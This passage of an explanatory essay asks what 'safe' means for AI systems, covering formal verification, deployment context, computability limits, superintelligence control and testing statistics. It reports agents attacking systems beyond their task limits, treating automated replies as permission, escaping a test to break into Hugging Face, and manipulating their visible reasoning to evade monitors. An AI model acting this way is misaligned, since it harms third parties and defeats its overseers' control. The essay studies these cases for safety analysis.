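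Most software has no such proof, mainly because producing one takes so much effort. The work on seL4 took about 20 person-years, and Ammann notes that such effort has tended to scale poorly as systems grow. Meanwhile, AI writes code much faster than people can verify it. Her example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrote a 16,000-line toolkit by itself. The toolkit is nearly twice as long as seL4's verified code, and human engineers would have needed two to 17 weeks to rewrite it.

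### Where the British programme stands

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme started in 2024 under Dalrymple and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

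That plan has changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have paid a new organisation to develop AI for the purpose. Dalrymple said general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and moved its applications to cybersecurity. It said it did this because progress had disproved one of its starting hypotheses, that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

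The autumn 2026 edition of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. Dalrymple had suggested, for example, a firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

The world models, the more ambitious part, were still mostly theory in mid-2026. Dalrymple expected useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish. In 2022 he estimated that the whole plan would take five to ten years, which some people thought absurdly fast. He now thinks that is too slow to stop anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous AI system, and hopes instead that well-behaved AI systems will use the tools to defend against bad ones.

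ARIA's programme now aims to use AI to verify software, which is worthwhile but leaves the AI itself unverified. This change of direction doesn't refute the account, because nobody found a flaw in the mathematics. But the original proposal depended on governments and companies agreeing to wait for proofs, and they haven't agreed.

Dalrymple says that proving an AI safe was never the goal of the programme. He compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put inside a containment vessel so that the whole arrangement is safe and still produces power. The AI would work in an isolated computer and produce either software or a small neural network that does one job, along with a proof. People would take out and use only what passed the check. For example, they might verify that the robots in a factory can make only protective masks, which is much easier than proving that a genetic sequence is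 harmless.

An output can satisfy its specification and still contain something unwelcome that the specification doesn't cover. Dalrymple proposes asking only for outputs that the specification fully determines. If a specification for a delivery route includes enough rules for breaking ties, exactly one route will satisfy it, and the AI can either give that route or fail. He estimates that tasks of this kind generate between 5% and 12% of economic output. They exclude most of what people now use AI for, including nearly all conversation.

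### Doing what was intended and doing no harm

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI researchers confuse safety with a system doing what people intended. This objection would apply even if every proof were easy. Engineers distinguish a **system requirement**, which describes what a system should do to meet somebody's needs, from a **safety requirement**, which limits the harm the system may do to its surroundings, including harm it does while working exactly as intended.

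Her example is a self-driving car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in just ahead of a lorry still meets the system requirement, so a proof that the car always reaches the correct lane would show that it is useful, but not that it is safe.

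Researchers often confuse safety with meeting system requirements. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as ensuring that systems "function as intended" while mitigating risks and preventing harm. Khlaaf would count only the part about risks and harm as safety. She applies the same criticism to "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems share human goals. In her terms, alignment is another system requirement, and a system with good intentions still needs a separate assessment of the harm it might do.

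A supporter of proofs can reply that a specification can be about harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* already calls for a safety specification that describes acceptable effects on the world, not the purpose of the system. Khlaaf's own safety requirement would be a good candidate. Suppose the car changes lanes at 25 metres per second while a driver comes up behind at 30. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she gets 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 metres closer before she brakes. If she then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, she gets another 5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres closer before she matches the car's speed. The car therefore needs a gap of about 14 metres, and an engineer could try to prove that it never changes lanes with less.

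The reply rebuts the charge that proofs can only be about intentions. But Khlaaf's example shows how hard it is to write a good specification about harm. Her rule protects only people who travel at legal speeds. A driver doing 40 metres per second would need a gap of nearly 80 metres, but the rule allows the car to pull out in front of him. The rule could also make the car do harm. If a child runs into the road, the car may be able to avoid her by swerving into the next lane, where the driver behind would have to brake at 3 metres per second squared. The rule forbids the swerve, even though braking that firmly is not dangerous.

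An engineer could find cases like these by studying accidents, talking to drivers and imagining what might go wrong, and then add exceptions for them, but this can't prove that her list is complete. A proof can show that a car will not cause the listed harms, but people have to judge by other means whether the list is good enough.

### The coding agent

On this account, the invented coding agent is not safe, because nobody has proved anything about it. Its clean run of 30,000 tasks is no more a proof than the million pairs of even numbers.

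The company has little hope of a proof about the model inside the agent, which would be far too large for present tools. It could follow Dalrymple's plan and leave the model unverified, but make all the agent's actions pass through a small, verified program. This program might block any command that could damage a database unless a complete backup exists on a computer that the agent can't reach. A proof would cover every command the agent could issue, so it would hold however many tasks the agent handles. If the assumptions about the hardware and the backups were right, the company could truthfully say that the agent cannot permanently destroy a customer's database by its own actions.

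Break-ins are harder to rule out. The company could allow connections only to a fixed list of websites and prove that no others get through. But the agent could attack one of the sites on the list, and a request that exploits a flaw in a server can look much like an ordinary one. To forbid all such requests, the company would need a definition of a break-in that covers flaws nobody has discovered yet.

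The agent also writes software that customers run on their own machines. The company could require the agent to supply a proof with each program, for instance a proof that the program deletes files only from folders the customer has named. Customers would then have to name the right folders. If a customer lists the folder containing her accounts by mistake, the program may delete them even though the proof is correct.

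## Safe as a feature of the whole deployment

A customer who names the wrong folder can lose her accounts even though the program and its proof are both correct. On the fourth account of safety, cases like hers are typical. Harm depends on who uses a model, which tools and safeguards it has, and what surrounds it, so only a deployment can be safe or unsafe, not a model on its own. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a ladder is safe by inspecting the ladder alone, because the same ladder may be safe against a brick wall and dangerous on an icy path.

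### What a model cannot know

The best-known case for this view is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached, as many honest managers' emails do every week. The harm lies in the attachment, which the model does not have access to, so the only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails.

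Narayanan and Kapoor make similar arguments about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed not to help him would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. In all these cases the attacker can get help without defeating the model's safeguards, by leaving out the fact that would make his request look bad. They compare the search for a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

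They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, catch phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also want outsiders to lead the search for new ways to misuse a model, because developers have a reason not to look. A developer that found its model was useful to hackers, and couldn't prevent this, would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

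The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument is weaker for accidents. They also allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers refuse all intimate images anyway, because this inconveniences their customers much less than refusing all emails would. So a developer willing to refuse many innocent people can sometimes prevent misuse inside the model, even when the model lacks the relevant facts.

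Developers have since found ways to give a model more of the context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about violence or self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. One of OpenAI's safeguards combines warning signs from several conversations. The company also trained Astra so that it can be more cautious with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. This weakens the claim that a model has to judge each request without context. But the extra information comes from the system around the model, as the deployment account would predict. An attacker could also still spread questions over several user accounts.

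### Working parts in failed systems

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of disasters. (AUC is a common score for how well a model performs on a test.) It calls safety "emergent", meaning that it results from how the parts of a system interact and is hard to find in any one of them. A traffic jam is emergent in this sense, because inspecting each car would not reveal the cause.

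Its clearest example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added a new subsystem to the airliner and argued to regulators that its success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, and pilots did not know about key differences. After a series of fatal accidents, the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. The subsystem's record in the tanker was poor evidence of how it would behave in the airliner with different crews.

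In one example from AI, a model that helped decide which patients should get extra care used the cost of each patient's treatment as a sign of how ill they were. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias, but a test of how accurately it handled costs would not have revealed this problem.

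The organisation that runs a system is also part of the deployment. Leveson credits the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme with losing no submarines, but *Unsafe at any AUC* counts one loss, the USS *Scorpion*. The navy had cut safety-critical work from the *Scorpion*'s planned overhaul to return it to service sooner. Whether or not the submarine belongs in the programme's record, the people responsible for it had less time to look after it, even though its design had not become worse.

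Adding a person to check a machine may also help less than it seems to. People who watch a machine without controlling it tend to become complacent, which makes them a weak safeguard, and a company that adds one may mainly gain someone to blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver in the car.

These disasters are weaker evidence about how often such arrangements fail, because they all ended badly and many rushed projects with poor communication presumably did not. Some can also be interpreted differently. *Unsafe at any AUC* reports that investigators found no specific component failure at Chernobyl, but the reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power as they went in, and many engineers would call that a defective component. The 737 MAX still shows that a part that is safe in one system may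 not be safe in another.

Anyone who accepts that safety is a feature of the whole deployment has to describe the deployment before judging its safety. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the **operational design domain** from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. A company might state that its taxi is designed for dry city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Like Habli, she thinks nobody can judge the safety of a general-purpose model without a stated setting.

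### One model in several configurations

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. If safety depends on the whole deployment and not the model alone, the two products can differ in safety, and each needs its own assessment.

A test of GPT-6 Astra shows how easily people can confuse a model with a product. Before Astra's public release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set it cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and counted how often it attacked software outside the limits of the task. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering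 with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

The 29.2% rate therefore doesn't apply to the released product. Customers use Astra with the classifiers on, and most never give it a difficult hacking challenge. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

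But the test does show how much the other safeguards may have to stop. AISI did not measure how many attacks the classifiers miss, but if they missed one in 100, about three runs in every 1,000 would still end in a completed attack under the same conditions. AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and that isolating and monitoring the model may also be necessary.

Even the wording of a task can make a large difference. In a separate set of AISI runs, described in the OpenAI system card, Astra attacked targets outside the intended limits in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet. The same model did so in 2 of 500 runs, about 30 times less often, when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

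Safety also depends on whether a person answers the model's requests for permission, since a person who reads a request can refuse it. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

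The surroundings include whoever is defending against an attack. In December, AISI published the results of a test on a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every run they completed. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no security team was watching it, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

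A model's abilities also depend on how much its user spends. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and AISI noted that a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power in its tests changes the ability it measures. A model's ability is therefore always its ability with particular tools and a particular budget.

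### What the model brings with it

One objection to the claim that a model is neither safe nor unsafe is that some of its tendencies will go with it into every deployment. Similarly, a dog that bites strangers will bring that habit to every home it lives in. A fence and a muzzle help, and the dog would hurt nobody on an empty island, but a family choosing a pet still wants to know whether it bites.

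AISI's September results support this objection. On the same kind of test, the three models' rates of completed attacks ranged from zero to 29.2%, a difference that must come largely from the models. Changing the instructions also made a large difference in the separate runs, so the evidence suggests that both the model and its setting matter. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes this middle position, arguing that some safety measures work best inside the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so a rule that excludes either is unhelpful.

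Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument also loses its force when nobody is misusing the model. A model that writes an email can't see the attachment that a criminal will add later. But when an agent decides to attack a stranger's server, it already has the relevant information. In AISI's runs, Astra frequently considered the limits of its task and still often broke them. Better training might help with that, but better email scanners wouldn't. OpenAI describes the model's alignment as "the primary lever" for preventing such behaviour, with monitoring as extra protection.

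*Unsafe at any AUC* is less useful here because it rejects questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. The paper is right that an agent can do damage only with access that some organisation has given it or failed to deny it. But the organisation can't decide how much access to allow without knowing what the agent tends to do with it.

A weaker version of the account still holds despite this objection. Whether people come to harm depends on the whole deployment, but the model is one of its most important parts and the one that every deployment shares. If a developer removes a dangerous tendency from the model, every customer benefits, including those who would never have set up good safeguards.

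### Harm before release

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Because OpenAI was running these agents in an internal test, a condition on public release could not have prevented the attack.

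Other organisations had similar failures. Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's tests, after a mistake left an outside testing environment connected to the internet. AISI then found the same problem in one of its evaluations. It reported that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and said it knew of no real-world harm.

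A test is a deployment too, so these cases are consistent with treating safety as a feature of the whole deployment, even though nobody had yet released the agents for public use. A test's users are researchers, its tools may include an internet connection, and its surroundings include everyone the agents can reach through that connection. AISI already defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe within a particular "training or deployment context".

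A system can be more dangerous during testing than after release. According to OpenAI, AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's, and disabled the classifiers to measure underlying ability. Both choices made the test more informative but removed protections that customers would have. Car makers face the same problem when they push a prototype to its limits, so they do it on a closed track.

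If each deployment can be safe or unsafe, each needs its own conditions, starting with the first. Criteria that apply only at public release come too late to protect anyone the agents can reach during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI now says that for models with Astra's cyber abilities, its safeguards must cover malicious users and unauthorised action by the model, "both during development and before deployment".

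On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Its monitors could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity, and it planned to recommend security controls to outsiders who ran the riskier tests. The system card adds that Astra models must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use and then spend an initial period under restrictions. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new requirements.

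The company tightened these controls only after the Hugging Face incident. Setting them in advance is difficult because a model in training can gain new abilities between rounds of tests. A developer therefore has to rely partly on a forecast of the model's abilities, and if that forecast is too low, the agents may be running under safeguards meant for a weaker model.

### Models that anyone can download

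Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer then doesn't know who is using the model or with what tools, and can't stop users from removing its safeguards. If safety depends on the deployment, the developer no longer controls most of what makes the model safe or unsafe.

On this account, safety is a feature of the whole deployment, not of the model. But when the weights are downloadable, the model is the only part the developer can still make safer before release. One way to do this is to filter the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well in downloadable models of proteins, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is further training by the user.

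Developers who publish a model's weights also give up a useful safeguard, which is monitoring for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to detect misuse afterwards than to build a model that refuses when it should. An analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to judge each request as it comes. People may also behave better if they could lose their account or face prosecution. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, whether or not its weights are public, but this would do little to stop misuse of a copy on a criminal's own computer.

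They still don't conclude that all downloadable models are dangerous. They found that open models added little marginal risk by helping people find security flaws automatically, but a substantial marginal risk of intimate images made without consent. They wrote this in 2024, and the finding about security flaws may not hold for much stronger models. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, a downloadable model might match Astra's abilities between January and April 2027, without OpenAI's classifiers around it. This is only a rough guide to how long defenders have to prepare, because Astra may be harder to catch up with than its predecessors.

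If safety depends on the whole deployment, a developer could blame any harm on whoever set the deployment up. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how early factory owners and machine designers similarly blamed workers for their injuries. This excuse is weak for downloadable weights, because the developer chose to give up control and could foresee that some users would remove the safeguards. Toy makers don't control what happens in a customer's home either, but they design toys knowing that small children will put them in their mouths.

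A developer who wants to call a downloadable model safe has to show that it would be safe in almost any setting where it is likely to be used, including one where a hostile user has trained it not to refuse requests. A small program that sorts mail could easily pass this test, but a model that can attack well-defended computers might pass only if the rest of the world had defences strong enough to stop it.

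### The coding agent

On this account, nobody can say whether the invented coding agent is safe until the company describes a deployment. The agent might be safe for a hobbyist who gives it a copy of his files and reads its work before using it, but unsafe for a hospital that gives it the password to live patient records and leaves it running overnight. Its 30,000 clean tasks came from the company's own setup, which may not resemble either of these deployments.

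Suppose the agent wrongly wipes a customer's database once in every 10 million tasks, or about once a day. If 99% of the affected customers have a backup that the agent can't reach, a database is lost for good about once every 100 days. If only half do, one is lost for good about every other day. The company could reduce these losses as much by requiring backups as by improving the agent.

Backups don't protect a stranger whose server the agent breaks into. To call its service safe for strangers, the company would have to consider the agent's tendencies, its internet access, the monitoring, and how quickly someone could stop it. The company should have considered these before the test too, because if the agent had internet access during those 30,000 tasks, it could already have reached strangers' servers.

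## Can a highly capable AI system be safe in principle?

The company could fix many of the coding agent's faults with backups, a restricted internet connection or a longer test. Some researchers believe that no amount of such work could make a much more capable system safe. Most of them are concerned with **superintelligence**, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. Whether they are right depends partly on what kind of safety they mean.

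### Three promises a company might make

A company might promise that its agent will never harm anyone, which is a promise of unqualified safety. It might instead promise that the agent will take at most ten seriously harmful actions a year, which is safety to a stated degree. Or it might promise that the agent can't permanently destroy a database as long as the customer's backups work, which is safety that depends on a stated assumption.

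A bank can honestly say that its vault door will resist a drill for an hour, even though it can't promise that nobody will ever break in. Similarly, if an argument rules out the unqualified promise about AI, a company may still be free to make either of the other two.

### Why no checker works on every program

The most rigorous argument comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can and can't work out. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. A procedure may work for many programs, but for at least one it will give the wrong answer or never answer.

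No checker can read any program and always report correctly whether it will ever delete a file. Suppose one existed. Someone could then write a program that runs a copy of the checker on its own text. If the checker reports that the program will delete a file, the program prints "hello" and stops. If the checker reports that it won't, the program deletes a file. The checker is wrong in both cases. The same argument works for any other behaviour, because the program can always do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

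*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure solves it for every program. The paper then describes a program that runs some other calculation in isolation and harms people if that calculation finishes, but not otherwise. A perfect detector of harmful programs could be used to find out whether any calculation finishes, which would solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

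To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that at least one of its possible actions would harm people. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise.

The last part of this definition is important because a procedure that blocks every action prevents harm but also blocks harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues have ruled out a procedure that blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one. They have not ruled out one that blocks any action it cannot classify as harmless, though such a procedure might allow a superintelligence to do very little.

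The theorem is therefore an objection only to unqualified safety. Even there, it rules out only a universal method of confirming safety, so a system could be perfectly harmless even if nobody can prove it.

### Two short programs

Engineers can reply that they don't need to check every possible program, only the one they are building. Here is a program of two lines:

1. Ask for the user's name.
2. Print "Hello" and the name.

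This program never deletes a file, because neither line deletes anything. Here is another:

1. Search the odd numbers in order until one equals the sum of its smaller divisors.
2. Delete the company's accounts.

The even number 6 equals the sum of its smaller divisors, 1 + 2 + 3. Nobody has found an odd number with this property or proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether the second program would ever reach its second line. But a programmer who cares about the accounts has no reason to write such a program. Engineers who want a proof can choose a design that makes one possible, as the developers of the seL4 operating-system core did.

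People can sometimes settle even the awkward cases one at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. At one small size, the best candidate they knew of ran for 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other programs seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the candidate was the busy beaver for that size. There is still no method that works for every size.

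Alfonseca and colleagues don't think this reply helps with superintelligence. They argue that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains. A system that could help with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and would take the state of the world as its input.

That is plausible, but it is a prediction about what engineers will be able to do and what a useful system needs, so it doesn't follow from the theorem. Today's language models are in one respect easier to analyse than the programs in the proof, because the number of calculations behind each word is known in advance, so the model is certain to finish producing it. But there are far too many calculations to analyse, and nobody can define harm as precisely as "deletes a file".

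### Prediction, explanation and control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and related papers, that people can't fully predict, explain or control advanced AI. The word "fully" suggests that he is arguing against claims of complete safety. But if he is right, claims about a system's degree of safety are also doubtful, because it is hard to estimate how often a system will do harm if nobody can predict or understand it.

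His argument about prediction rests mainly on logic. If a person could always predict what a smarter system would decide, she could make the same decisions herself, so the system would not be smarter than she is. This is close to a proof, but it covers only exact decisions. A beginner can't predict a strong chess program's next move, yet she can be confident that it will beat her, and its programmer may be able to prove that it makes only legal moves. Safety often depends on looser predictions like these.

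Yampolskiy argues that a complete explanation of a large network's decision would be too complicated for anyone to follow, while a simple one would leave something out. This is true, but a mechanic who explains why the brakes failed also leaves out almost everything about the car, and the driver still learns what she needs to know. How much a useful explanation of an AI system has to leave out is an empirical question.

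The evidence so far favours Yampolskiy. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, but that "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". He adds that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, or apply what they have learned to new situations, and he thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. This is the state of the science in 2026, and a discovery could change it.

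Yampolskiy's argument about control uses the paradoxical order "Disobey!" An AI system that obeys this order has disobeyed it, and one that disobeys has obeyed. No system can consistently follow such an order, but neither can a soldier or a dog. People need an AI system that stops when they tell it to, not one that can follow contradictory orders, and no theorem determines whether a system will stop when told.

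His example of a self-driving car whose passenger shouts at it to stop is more persuasive. A car that takes this literally stops in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible car pulls over at the next safe place. A still more intelligent one works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives on to a rest stop. Each car may serve the passenger better than the last, but each also leaves him with less say over what it does. The example shows a real conflict between help and control, but not that the conflict is always serious. The passenger may be happy to let the car choose where to stop if he can still overrule it.

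Developers partly control today's systems. Pachocki observes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits on their actions.

### An aligned system beyond control

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman raise a different worry, arguing that keeping people in control is a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

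NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the view that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, could end up beyond human control. Altman wrote in a separate post that "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, a developer that calls its system safe on the assumption that it is aligned may also need to assume that people can still understand it well enough to control it.

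A ten-year-old king with a brilliant and completely loyal regent might sign every law after the regent has explained it in terms he can follow. The laws may be excellent, but the king isn't really governing, and he couldn't tell if the regent made a mistake.

One objection is that a perfectly aligned system would know that people want to stay in control, and would leave the decisions to them. The system could offer people a choice each time, but it would still have to decide which options to mention and how to describe them. When people can't understand the matter for themselves, the system's description may largely settle what they choose.

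The king may be perfectly safe under a good regent if harm means only injury and damage, but not if losing the power to govern is itself a harm. On either definition he has lost a safeguard, because he could no longer correct a regent who turned out to be less loyal than he seemed.

Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

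Monitoring has become harder as models have improved. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki says models are getting better at manipulating this reasoning and can also do more without writing any.

### Measuring how far ahead a system is

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The model reads a text and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a better model has a lower score. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model would get the same score by guessing among four equally likely tokens each time.

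Pachocki had suggested the measure eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models, which gained skills in mathematics and cybersecurity. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. A small change in the score can evidently accompany a very large change in ability.

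Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki admits. The most serious is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore build a much more powerful system while staying within a perplexity limit, which is a good reason to use other evaluations too. Perplexity also has an unknown minimum. Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If the thresholds were evenly spaced, the later steps could be the most dangerous.

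Companies also test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The limits are meant to be relative to people, but a model's skill at predicting text doesn't directly show how far its abilities exceed people's.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals, since it says it paused work on its best models in September "at a real competitive cost". But it also published perplexity figures that give those rivals useful information.

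A limit would also create a safety risk. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other AI. If most companies respected a limit and one ignored it, the others might have nothing strong enough to stop its systems.

### Whether AI differs from other powerful technologies

Many engineers would say that the lack of a guarantee doesn't set AI apart, because "safe" has always been a matter of degree for powerful technologies. An aircraft can be safe on the acceptable-risk account even though some aircraft crash. Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary computer programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of these without any formal guarantee of safety. But they leave open whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

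People also rely on things they can't fully explain. Scientists don't completely understand how general anaesthetics make a patient unconscious, but surgeons use them because of their safety record. A healthy patient's chance of dying from one is now roughly one in 100,000.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a similarly limited standard for AI. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". He is responding to a central argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His standard is much easier to meet than one that requires good behaviour in every conceivable situation. But a developer still has to know which inputs matter, and a very capable system may encounter some that its developer never imagined.

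### Failures that nobody can learn from

Anaesthetics have a good safety record partly because doctors learned from deaths. In 1848, 15-year-old Hannah Greener died after breathing chloroform to have a toenail removed. Over the following decades, doctors learned to control the dose and watch the patient's breathing. They could do this because, after each death, they were still able to treat the next patient differently.

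If an AI system killed everyone, or permanently took control from people, nobody could use the lesson to build a better one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, says in *The Problem* (2024) that its research scientists believe the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

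The possibility of an unrecoverable failure makes it harder to support a claim that an AI system is safe to a stated degree, because risk is usually measured by counting failures. An anaesthetic with a 10% death rate would kill about 100 of its first 1,000 patients, and doctors would stop using it. Suppose instead that each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe. The chance of getting through five generations without one is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so people could easily reach the sixth and conclude that the risk was tiny.

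This doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, and 10% is only an example. Developers can also learn from weaker systems whose failures people survive, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack. It is hard to know how far those lessons apply to stronger systems, because a system too weak to take control has never had a real opportunity to do so, and its good behaviour is limited evidence about one that could.

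Physicists faced a similar problem before the first atomic test in 1945, when some had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by trying it, so they used what they already knew about nuclear reactions to calculate that it wouldn't happen. They claimed that the test was safe under stated assumptions, and they had good evidence for those assumptions.

AI developers can't yet make a comparable calculation for a superintelligence, because they lack the theory of generalisation that Pachocki describes. They need such a calculation less while their systems are weak enough for people to survive the failures and correct them.

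## Can testing show that a system is safe?

Developers can learn something about how often an AI system fails by testing it, as long as people can survive its failures. The company with the coding agent tested it on 30,000 tasks and saw no seriously harmful action. A short calculation shows how much the company can conclude from this result.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose every task carries the same small chance *p* of serious harm, and what happens in one task has no effect on the others. Each task then has a 1 − *p* chance of being clean, and the chance that *n* tasks are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is therefore the one for which

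(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

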